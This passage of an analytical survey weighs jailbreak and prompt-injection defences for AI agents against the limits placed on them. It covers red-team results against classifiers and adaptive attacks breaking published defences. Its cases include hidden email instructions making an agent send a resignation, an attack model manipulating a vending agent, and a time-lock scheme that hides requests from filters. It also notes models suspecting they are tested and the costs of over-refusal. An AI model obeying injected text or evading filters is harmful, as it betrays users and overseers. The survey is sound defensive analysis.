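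Language is harder still because it has no good equivalent of a small change. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and the same request can be written in entirely different words. Certificates for language models therefore tend to cover narrow changes, such as extra words at the end of a message. Suppose a filter checks each message and the 20 versions made by removing between one and 20 words from the end. If an attacker adds up to 20 words to the end of a request that the filter would block, one of these versions is the original request, so the filter still blocks it. But the attacker can reword the request instead. The filter also has 21 chances to block an innocent message by mistake, so an error rate of 0.1 per cent could rise to about 2 per cent.

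### Constitutional Classifiers

Developers of language models have mostly relied on safeguards that they can test but not certify. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair of classifiers that Anthropic trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language, which allow, for example, explaining school chemistry but not helping someone purify a restricted chemical. The classifiers learn from large numbers of harmless and harmful examples that a language model writes using these rules. One classifier checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it mid-sentence.

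Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that works on most questions in a field. A would-be weapon maker without expertise needs many reliable answers, so a universal jailbreak is much more dangerous than a single lapse. The testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Some extracted harmful information, but nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One apparent success came from an ordinary bug that let the system keep sending text for a moment after the classifier flagged a problem.

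Because the prototype refused so many requests, Anthropic trained a less restrictive pair of classifiers. In automated tests, a model with these classifiers refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent without them. The classifiers increased the share of real requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. The 3,000 hours of human attack tested the prototype, so they are much weaker evidence about the later version.

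In the first design, the classifier that checked the answer had no access to the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, fixed this weakness with an "exchange" classifier that reads both. They then reduced the computation needed by adding a first stage that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the protected model already computes while writing its answer. The probe needs almost no extra computation and passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the larger classifier.

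Testers tried to get each system to answer eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk flaw if it got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | High-risk flaws | Attempts | Real requests refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
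| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

If the older design added about 24 per cent to the cost of running a model, the final version would add less than 1 per cent.

The improvement in security is less certain. At the two-stage system's rate, testers would have found about 1.7 flaws in 198,000 attempts, so they would have found one or none nearly half the time by chance. Even at the older design's rate, this would happen about 12 per cent of the time. The calculation treats attempts as independent, which they are not, but it shows that a single flaw is weak evidence of an improvement. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the final version during about 1,700 hours of attack. Nobody found one in the two-stage version during the paid testing programme either, but experts working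 outside the programme did, using substantial effort and automated tools.

Bloomfield and Rushby object that built-in guardrails may share the model's mistakes. This applies especially to the probe, because it reads the model's internal numbers. This dependence may help against jailbreaks, since a model writing out a dangerous procedure probably represents it internally, however the attacker has disguised the request. Cunningham and colleagues also found that a separate classifier's scores agreed less with the probe's than with those of another separate classifier. Combining the probe with a separate classifier therefore caught attacks that either alone would have missed.

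### The cost of refusing the wrong people

A safeguard that blocks a legitimate user makes the service less available. At the extreme, a model that refused every request would be immune to jailbreaks but would provide no service.

Classifiers that cover a narrow range of weapons refuse 0.05 per cent of requests, or one in 2,000, which most users would never notice. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of a model that was also very good at hacking, with much broader safeguards that pass blocked requests to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered them. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi estimated that they acted on about 5 per cent of ordinary queries, a hundred times the rate for the weapons classifiers. thezvi still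 thought the trade-off worthwhile, because the realistic alternative was for everyone to use the weaker model all the time.

Safeguards mainly hinder people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the safeguards on Fable 5.2 block most biology research and security tests in which experts break into a client's systems with permission. These users can apply for access to a less restricted model. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers the newer model's safeguards just as robust.

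A safeguard that gets better at telling attackers from legitimate users can refuse fewer legitimate users without helping more attackers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor in both respects. But sometimes there is a trade-off. In coding tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than the previous Sonnet model but also refused more harmless ones. It is therefore hard to judge a safeguard by its refusal rate for attacks unless the developer also reports the rate for legitimate users.

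### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The strongest evidence against relying on the model comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. It tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers that proposed these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but they had used fixed lists of old attacks or automated attacks not adapted to the defence.

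Nasr and colleagues gave plenty of computing power to programs that propose an attack, score the result and improve the next proposal. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. The table shows how often their automated attacks succeeded.

| Type of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
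| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Tests the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
| | MELON | 95% |

MetaSecAlign had let through only 2 per cent of attacks on a fixed benchmark. MELON depended partly on a secret, but an attacking program that knew nothing about the defence still succeeded 76 per cent of the time. On a subset of the tests that both people and programs attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent, while the human attackers between them succeeded in all.

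Adversarial training helps on CIFAR-10 because it includes the inner part of the formula, the search for the worst case. The training-based defences that failed used a fixed collection of attacks, which leaves that search out. Nasr and colleagues note that for images, too, only training with the search inside the loop gave meaningful robustness. The search is much harder with text. An attack on an image classifier takes dozens of passes through the model, whereas one well-known automated attack on language models needs 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 queries, to improve a passage of 20 tokens (words or parts of words).

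These results do not show that every safeguard is equally weak. The 12 defences did not include Constitutional Classifiers, and the attackers had an easier task because they needed only one harmful answer or hijacked action at a time, while Anthropic's testers needed a single strategy that worked on most of a set of questions. Some of the automated attacks could also see a detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth using against unsophisticated attackers. They conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust, so the value of a test is limited by the effort put into the attack.

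### What defenders say, and the newest figures

Google argues that a defence that can be broken is still useful if attacking it takes a lot of resources. According to Google DeepMind (2025), its engineers trained Gemini on prompt injections generated by an automated attacker, with little effect on ordinary tasks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* says they also continuously run adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions, a slower form of the search for new attacks that fixed training sets leave out. SecurityWeek reports that one adaptive attack on an email assistant succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6 per cent against Gemini 2.5. An attack that works more than half the time still takes few resources, so Google adds other layers, such as classifiers and requests for the user's confirmation, to force attackers into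 methods that take more resources or are easier to spot.

Newer models resist attack much better. AI developers publish their test results in system cards, documents that accompany each major model. The prompt-injection figures below come from tests in 2026 and show how often the attacker succeeded. The computer-use figures cover a single attempt, and an attacker can try again.

| Model | Test | No added safeguards | With safeguards |
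|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 17.8% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Computer use | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Web browsing | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Web browsing | 0.68% | 0% |

hugobowne, in *Prompt Injection Robustness*, collects these results. The improvement took only about two months, from February to April, and most of it came from the model itself. On web browsing, Mythos Preview without safeguards did better than Opus 4.6 with them. Its 0.68 per cent is one success in 148 cases, however, and even no successes in 148 cases would be unsurprising if the true rate were 1 or 2 per cent.

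Later models have kept most of this gain. Digital Applied (2026) gives a rate of 0.41 per cent for adaptive attacks on Fable 5 in coding tasks, compared with 2.09 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. Some outside evidence comes from a prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, had the best result so far on that benchmark.

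OpenAI's tests have become more demanding. The December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2 describes tests against "known" prompt injections, the kind of test that Nasr and colleagues had criticised two months earlier. By August 2026 OpenAI had trained a model, GPT-Red, to carry out attacks in its tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions. When the malicious instructions were hidden in material that an agent reads, such as emails and web pages, the rate was 3.77 per cent, about 75 times as high. An email assistant is exposed to this second kind of attack because it has to read messages from strangers.

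Results also depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded when the same model operated a computer through its screen. A buyer who saw only the coding result would have badly underestimated the risk of letting the model use a computer. Figures from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company chooses its own attacks and tasks.

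Judging whether an attack has succeeded can also be hard. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from another model and the rest contained only publicly available information. Anthropic may well be right, but it was assessing its own product.

The models may also recognise that they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected this more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that finding no failures in its tests of whether the model behaves as intended does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

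## The case that some uses of AI cannot be assured at all

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to read patients' notes, letters and emails and set the doses on their infusion pumps. Anyone who can email the hospital might be able to hide an instruction in the message. The developers can't show that the agent will always ignore such instructions, and they can't say how often it would obey one. An ordinary program could reject any dose above a fixed maximum, but a dose that one patient needs may kill another. On this view, the hospital should not use the agent for this job, however well it does in tests.

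If developers can neither remove a failure nor limit how often it happens or how much harm it does, nobody has grounds to call the system dependable. The responsible choice is to keep it out of any job where that failure would be unacceptable. The argument doesn't assume that an attack is likely.

The argument also does not apply to many uses, because the harm is often easy to limit. A shop can let an AI agent grant refunds and have an ordinary program cap the total at £1,000 a day. Even if attackers fooled the agent every time, they could not take more than that.

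### How databases separate data from instructions

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, argues that some uses of AI cannot be assured against prompt injection. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, wrote it.

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up their orders by typing their names, and a careless programmer pastes each name into the middle of a command:

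`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Ada'`

An attacker types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name, and the command becomes:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '' OR '1'='1'`

Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns everybody's orders. The remedy is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the name separately:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?`

The database treats the input for the question mark only as a value to compare. If the attacker types the same text as before, the database looks for a customer whose name is `' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody. Nothing the attacker types there can become a command, so the programmer doesn't have to foresee particular attacks.

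A language model receives the developer's instructions and the outside material as one stream of tokens, with no separate place for data, and predicts the next token from all of it. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate can hide a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so.

Developers can put tags around the CV and train the model to treat tagged text as data. This makes attacks harder, but the tags are themselves tokens, and the model usually, but not always, treats the text inside them as data. David C says such methods try to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one, and he advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is especially weak, because attackers can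 keep rewording the request.

The argument applies to current models, and David C says only that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever fix prompt injection properly. A future design might keep instructions and data apart, but the line between them is harder to draw in ordinary language than in SQL. For example, a user who tells an assistant to do whatever Priya asks in her email wants the assistant to take instructions from the data.

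### The confusable deputy

A confused deputy is a program that somebody tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Suppose a printing service has permission to write to any file on a company's computers. An employee who isn't allowed to change the payroll file asks the service to save its output there, and the service overwrites the file. Programmers can fix this by making the service check the employee's permissions before it writes.

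David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because no such fix removes its confusion. Designers should therefore assume that anyone who can get text in front of the model can use every tool it has. David C takes a simple rule from an online discussion involving Simon Willison, which is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. A model reading a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let that stranger do.

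David C also recommends safeguards outside the model, such as CaMeL, and logs that might expose an attacker's early failed attempts. If the system can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) summarises similar advice to companies from security specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a training organisation. The specialists say that "the model is never the control". An agent should be unable to fetch any record its user couldn't fetch, and a person should approve any high-impact action, however confident the agent is.

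The history of SQL injection is a reason to impose such limits early. Attacks peaked around 2010, after websites everywhere had come to depend on databases, and developers adopted better habits only after a decade of leaks. Website owners could use parameterised queries to fix the problem, but a company that builds a language model into something critical may find that the only full remedy is to remove it.

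### OpenAI's position

In October 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an agent that can click and type in the user's accounts. According to Fortune (2025), security researchers then showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate the agent.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concedes that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It describes an attack, discovered by OpenAI's own automated attacker, that starts with a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

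OpenAI promised to keep finding attacks and training against them, so that attacks become harder and more expensive. Although it did not conclude that people should keep such agents away from their email, it advised users to leave the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need and to give it specific tasks. These are restrictions on use, but OpenAI left most of them to the user.

By March 2026 OpenAI's emphasis had changed. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares prompt injection to the tricks con artists play on people, and says that designers must limit the damage even when a trick works. One malicious email, posing as a follow-up about a company restructuring, had succeeded in half the tests. OpenAI is more optimistic here about the long run. It expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist such tricks better than a person would, but adds that using one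 may be too expensive for some purposes.

OpenAI has since widened what its agents do. Its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents, each with its own computer and access to whatever apps the user connects. Users decide what the agents may do alone, and a separate check runs before they act.

### How a long prompt can bring out bad behaviour

The NCSC's argument comes from how today's models process text. Some researchers have tried to prove that certain defences must fail.

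Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part, P₊, and an ill-behaved part, P₋. The probability that the model produces a given text is:

P(text) = αP₋(text) + (1 − α)P₊(text)

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before any prompt. Safety training makes α small, but a prompt changes how much weight each part has, because the model continues a text in the style of whichever part was more likely to have written it.

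Suppose α is one in a million, and an attacker writes sentences that are each ten times as likely to come from the ill-behaved part as from the well-behaved part. Each sentence multiplies the odds of bad behaviour by ten, so the odds are even after six sentences and 100 to 1 in favour of bad behaviour after eight. If the developers make α a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs only three more sentences to reach the same odds.

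In general, Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

β measures how easy it is to tell the two parts apart from a sentence of the ill-behaved part's writing. In the example it is ln 10, or about 2.3. Behaviour is scored from −1 to +1, and ε is how close the attacker wants to bring the model's average score to the ill-behaved part's. If ε is 0.01, the example takes about nine sentences. Generating several answers and keeping the best-behaved one helps very little: choosing from a thousand answers adds three sentences.

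They tried this on a version of Meta's Llama 2 model. They trained a copy to be disagreeable, had the copy write prompts and fed these to the original. The theory predicted that the original's behaviour would change after about three sentences, and the result roughly matched.

According to the paper's abstract, such prompts exist for any behaviour the model has some probability of showing. But the theorem also requires the ill-behaved part to stay ill-behaved whatever the prompt, and to stay distinguishable from the other part however long the text becomes. Nobody can extract the two parts from a real model to check this, so the experiment used a specially trained copy.

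The theorem also covers only the model's next sentence, and one bad sentence does not amount to working instructions for a weapon. It does not account for a separate classifier that might block the prompt or the answer.

Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting the length of prompts could help in theory. But in the example, the theorem would still apply with a limit of 100 sentences unless α were as small as about one in 10^100. Reducing β looks more promising, because an attacker cannot shift the odds with sentences that both parts would write. Safety training may instead increase β, which appeared to be five times as large in the safety-trained model as in the original one. The researchers conjecture that training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

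### A request that no fast filter can recognise

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that check a prompt before the model sees it. The filter must let ordinary requests through. It must also run much faster than the model, since otherwise one might as well use the filter's technology in place of the model. The paper proves that for some models no such filter can work.

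The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which takes everyone but its maker a set amount of computing to solve. In one kind, the maker multiplies two secret primes to get n. The puzzle is to find the remainder when a number squared t times in a row is divided by n. Cryptographers believe that anyone who doesn't know the primes has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help.

With primes 7 and 11, n is 77. Squaring ten times from 2, and keeping only the remainder on division by 77 each time, gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10, or 1,024. Because (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, the maker can skip the ten squarings by replacing the exponent 1,024 with its remainder on division by 60, which is 4, and computing 2^4 = 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes and far more squarings.

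The attack then works like this:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not.
2. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random digits.
3. A program writes an innocent message. Wherever it would normally make a random choice of words, it uses the next digit, for example writing "begin" for 0 and "start" for 1. The result looks like any other innocent message from that program.
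4. The model recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

The filter can't distinguish this message from an innocent one without solving the puzzle. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, even a filter with much more computing power than the model fails. A similar theorem covers filters on the model's answers, but it uses a specially constructed definition of harm, under which an answer is harmful if it hides a puzzle with harmful contents.

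Step 4 is the weak point in applying the theorem to real assistants, which aren't built to search the wording of messages for hidden digits. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks, such as one on an Ethereum program in 2016 that cost more than $60 million. However, they have shown only that some models defeat every fast filter, and a particular chatbot may not be one of them. The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is much broader than this result.

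The result is more worrying for a customer who does not trust the model's developer, because a malicious developer could build in step 4 on purpose. A customer who sees only the model's inputs and outputs could not rely on a filter to prevent the attack. The theorem doesn't rule out defences that read the model's internal numbers, as Anthropic's probe does, or guards like CaMeL that limit actions instead of judging text.

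NIST describes another proof, based on Kurt Gödel's work in logic, that no fixed set of guardrails withstands every adaptive prompt. NIST concludes that organisations should keep monitoring and updating their guardrails. That may be enough for a chatbot if a few bad answers are tolerable, but it would not help the first patient whose infusion pump followed an attacker's instructions.

### People can be deceived too

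Hospitals employ nurses even though nurses can also fall for a forged note. OpenAI makes a similar point about customer service. A company expects customers to sometimes mislead its staff, so it limits the refunds that staff can give, and it can do the same with an agent.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands that an agent be impossible to fool. However, attackers can practise on a copy of an AI agent, which they cannot do with a person. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an experiment with an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red, the model OpenAI trained to carry out attacks, first practised on a simulation of the machine's agent. It then made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order an item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

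A trick that works on one copy of a model may also work on every other copy. Banks often require two employees to approve a large transfer, partly because it is harder to fool both. Two copies of the same model would provide much less protection, just as identical replicas do in an intrusion-tolerant system. The comparison with employees therefore supports limiting what agents can do, but the limits that work for people may not work for agents.

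### General impossibility and particular systems

A proof that no method works in every case does not rule out success in most cases. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop, but engineers still prove that particular programs stop.

In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) considers prompt injection impossible to prevent in general but says that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. On the benchmark he discusses, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8. OpenAI reports that attackers' success rate on a benchmark from Gray Swan, also over 15 attempts, fell from 27.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5 per cent against GPT-6 Astra.

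These improvements weaken the case for restricting jobs that can tolerate an occasional failure. They aren't enough for the infusion pumps, where even 2 per cent would be far too high. The risk also depends on the job. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1 per cent of the time, even with safeguards. A company could reasonably forbid that use and still allow the restricted coding work in which the same model resisted every attack.

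### The cost of keeping AI out

Restrictions can make a system useless. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* reports that pilot projects fail when companies constrain their agents too tightly, because customers want agents that can read private data, understand outside material and act on both.

So far the harm from prompt injection seems modest. SC Media's article says the best-known examples are still demonstrations by researchers and that no large company has yet suffered a widely known catastrophe. But it cites a Google study that found 32 per cent more malicious attempts on public web pages in February 2026 than in November 2025.

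A ban may also push people towards tools that nobody supervises. IBM found that organisations with a lot of unapproved AI use paid $670,000 more per data breach on average, according to Help Net Security. This doesn't prove that the unapproved tools caused the extra cost, since badly run organisations may have both more unapproved AI use and more expensive breaches.

Whether a failure is tolerable depends partly on what would happen without the AI. Suppose a charity receives 5,000 messages a day from people in danger and has enough staff to read 500. If an agent sorts the messages by urgency, hidden text in one of them might cause it to put the wrong message first. But without the agent, the staff would miss nine messages in ten. The charity should probably use the agent and have the staff read a random sample of the messages it ranks low.

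Nurses at the hospital already set the doses. They make mistakes, and an agent might make fewer. The hospital could estimate both rates of accidental error from trials, but the trials would not measure how often the agent would give a fatal dose if an attacker tried to make it do so.

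## Whether a claim can cover attacks that nobody has listed

Even if the hospital tests its dosing agent against every known attack, somebody may still invent a new one. The five positions first disagree about what this implies. People who would keep AI out of such jobs think nobody can give assurance against an attack that nobody has thought of, while people who build guards think they can justify a claim without knowing what the attacks will be.

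Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, writes that attackers have always exploited whatever defenders failed to anticipate. This is a sound objection to a claim whose only evidence is that the system has withstood every attack on a list, because the attacker can try something else. But engineers can also prove that a property holds for every input of a certain kind, limit the harm a system can do regardless of its inputs, or estimate how much they have not yet seen.

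### Proofs about every input of a kind

A proof describes the attacks it covers instead of listing them. A robustness certificate, for example, covers every picture within a certain distance of the original, including pictures that nobody has imagined.

*TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to sequences of events. Suppose a travel company's agent requests a $200 hotel payment and gets no reply, so the company pauses the agent. Pausing it does not recall the payment, which may already have gone through or may go through minutes later. The company needs to know which payments went through and when no more money can leave.

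Nandi and colleagues' payment service writes each payment in a journal before authorising it. To close the books, the service stops accepting new entries and waits until every payment in the journal has either gone through or become impossible. They have a machine-checked proof that no payment can happen after that. If the payment provider also reports truthfully, the journal shows exactly which payments were made. The proof holds for any number of requests in any order, so it covers every attack that consists of sending requests to the service.

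It does not cover a payment that bypasses the service, such as one made with a second set of credentials. Nandi and colleagues constructed two histories, one with a hidden payment and one without, that had identical records. No auditor who saw only the records could tell the two histories apart.

Thieves have exploited this kind of gap. According to Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, a hacker stole $31 million from the Ethereum blockchain in 2017 through a flaw in the code that implemented a protocol. The protocol had a formal proof of soundness, but the proof did not cover the code.

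An unknown attack can therefore succeed only if it falls outside the description. How much this helps depends on how closely the description matches what attackers can do. "Any sequence of requests to the payment service" includes nearly everything a hijacked agent could do with the company's money, but "any picture that differs slightly from this one" leaves out most of the pictures an attacker could show a classifier. The method also needs an exact definition of the property, and nobody has one for good travel advice.

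### A travel agent that may do anything

Engineers can also list harmful effects instead of attacks, as the DPASA team did in its model. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to book an employee's trip to Lisbon for no more than £1,200. The agent reads airline and hotel websites, and an attacker may have written some of the text on them. The engineers assume that the model may output anything, and work out which actions the agent could still take.

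The model has no access to the company's card. It can only send requests to a payment service, an ordinary program that starts with a balance of £1,200. The service rejects any request larger than the balance and subtracts every payment it makes, so the total paid plus the balance is always £1,200. Because the balance never falls below zero, the total paid can never exceed £1,200, however an attacker manipulates the model.

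Small mistakes can invalidate the argument. If the service accepts a request to pay −£5,000, the balance rises to £6,200. *Concordat* (2026), which describes software for controlling agents, reports that an early version of the software accepted negative amounts, so an agent that handed part of its budget to another could end up with more than it started with. The software also let agents continue after they had used up their dollar budgets. The developers fixed both flaws in the next version.

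The limit also fails if the hotel keeps the card number and later charges for a missed night, because that payment doesn't go through the service. The company could prevent this by using a card with its own £1,200 limit.

Limiting spending does not limit every kind of harm. A hijacked agent could cancel a £3,000 flight for another trip without spending anything. The engineers therefore need a rule for each kind of effect:

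| What the agent can do | Rule enforced outside the model | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | No more than £1,200, and only to approved travel firms | A useless or needlessly expensive trip |
| Cancel bookings | Only bookings for this trip | The loss of those bookings |
| Give out personal details | An ordinary program fills in the name and passport number, and the agent cannot add comments | The wrong hotel learns who is coming and when |
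| Write to the employee | Fixed messages with blanks for dates and places | A wrong date or place |
| Nothing | A person gets an alert if there is no booking a week before the trip | A late booking at a higher price |

The researchers whose design patterns Willison reported also studied a booking assistant. They warn that a hotel's description might tell the assistant to always book that hotel, choose an expensive suite, or put the user's data in the comments field. The rules in the table stop only the last of these attacks. The other two can waste up to £1,200 per trip. If the company books 1,000 trips a year and the same text works every time, the company could lose up to £1.2 million a year, so it may want an annual limit too.

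Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for agents that shop on people's behalf, uses the same reasoning. According to its security document, quoted in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026), preventing prompt injection is "infeasible" and every agent must count as a potential attacker. The protocol relies on constraints, such as a maximum price, to limit the damage. But one of its two sample shopping agents set no constraints, and the software treated an empty list as satisfied.

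Louck and colleagues could block attacks that left an inconsistency, such as a shopping cart that did not match what the shop had displayed. When a shop used a false claim to steer the agent to a more expensive product, the attack left no inconsistency, so they could only ask the user to confirm the extra spending. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues 48 threats to the protocol, likewise concludes that valid signatures do not ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted.

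### Finding the harms with STPA

A list of harms can also be incomplete. Engineers can make it more systematic with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for analysing hazards. It was developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025). For the travel agent, the four steps might go like this:

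1. Name the losses that nobody will accept, such as a stranded employee, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as the employee having no valid ticket.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls what, including the manager, the agent, the payment service and the airline.
3. For each action, ask whether it could cause a hazard if somebody takes it, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late.
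4. Work out what might cause each unsafe action.

The third step reveals a problem that is not in the table. The agent is allowed to cancel this trip's bookings, but if it cancels the old flight before the airline confirms the new one, the employee may have no flight. A rule that blocks the cancellation until the confirmation arrives prevents this, whether an attack, a bug or a bad guess by the model would have caused the early cancellation. The rule comes from the third step and attacks are considered only at the fourth, so missing an attack there does not weaken it.

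Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapted STPA to agents. In their example, which involves no attacker, a calendar agent moves a meeting because the user has an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it mentions the appointment in its email to a colleague. They asked what each person affected by the agent values, including the other people at the meeting, and turned the answers into rules for a program outside the agent. They used a tool to check every sequence of steps up to a certain length in a simplified model of the system. With the rules in place, the tool found no leak, though a longer sequence might still contain one.

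Mylius (2025) found in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that STPA can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss. This does not show that STPA finds every cause. Bloomfield and Rushby write that hazard analysis is "not an exact science" and depends on skill and experience. They think it is feasible for an agent that only arranges travel, because analysts can get an idea of what could go wrong from the agent's function. For a general-purpose assistant, the analysts would have to consider everything that anyone might use it for.

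Analysts can also miss harms by drawing the boundary of the system too narrowly. Bloomfield and Rushby cite studies in which STPA revealed previously unrecognised social hazards in a prescription-monitoring system and in a face recognition system for criminal justice. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), the developers of an AI tool that helps people carry out STPA applied STPA to the tool itself. They found hazards that never come up in the usual analysis, such as a tampered system description that steers the results.

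Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, imagine a case in which engineers limited what an assistant could do but overlooked a harm. The assistant, used by a financial firm, can only draft emails for a manager to review. An attacker hides an instruction in a news story, and the assistant follows it by adding advice to send money to a certain account. The busy manager sends the email to a client. Kumar and Jha say the firm needed a rule that text from news sources may inform a summary but may not recommend actions to the user. They call this rule enforceable, but enforcing it would require recognising recommendations, which may itself take AI.

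### What the limits cost

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested written rules on 207 tasks, including airline bookings and shop returns, with four AI models. One airline rule requires an agent to check that none of a reservation's flights has been taken before cancelling it. The Soteria system checks the agent's plan against the rules, then checks each action before it happens. No agent broke a rule, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the program that blocked actions used the same rules that defined a violation. While auditing the results, He and colleagues also found that they had written some rules wrongly and left others out.

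Soteria had a mixed effect on usefulness. On the airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded without breaking a rule 52 per cent of the time with no guard and 88 per cent with Soteria, partly because the checked plan gave the agent another way to proceed when the guard blocked an action. The cost per task rose from about $0.32 to $0.80. On a set of long computer tasks, the same model finished 30.2 per cent with no guard and 18.6 per cent with Soteria, although it broke rules in more than half of those it finished with no guard.

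A simple spending limit can block many requests. *APEX* (2026) reports experiments in which a limit cut agents' spending on online services by 27.3 per cent, but only 52.8 per cent of requests succeeded, because the program refused those that would have exceeded the budget. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how many of the refused requests people needed.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

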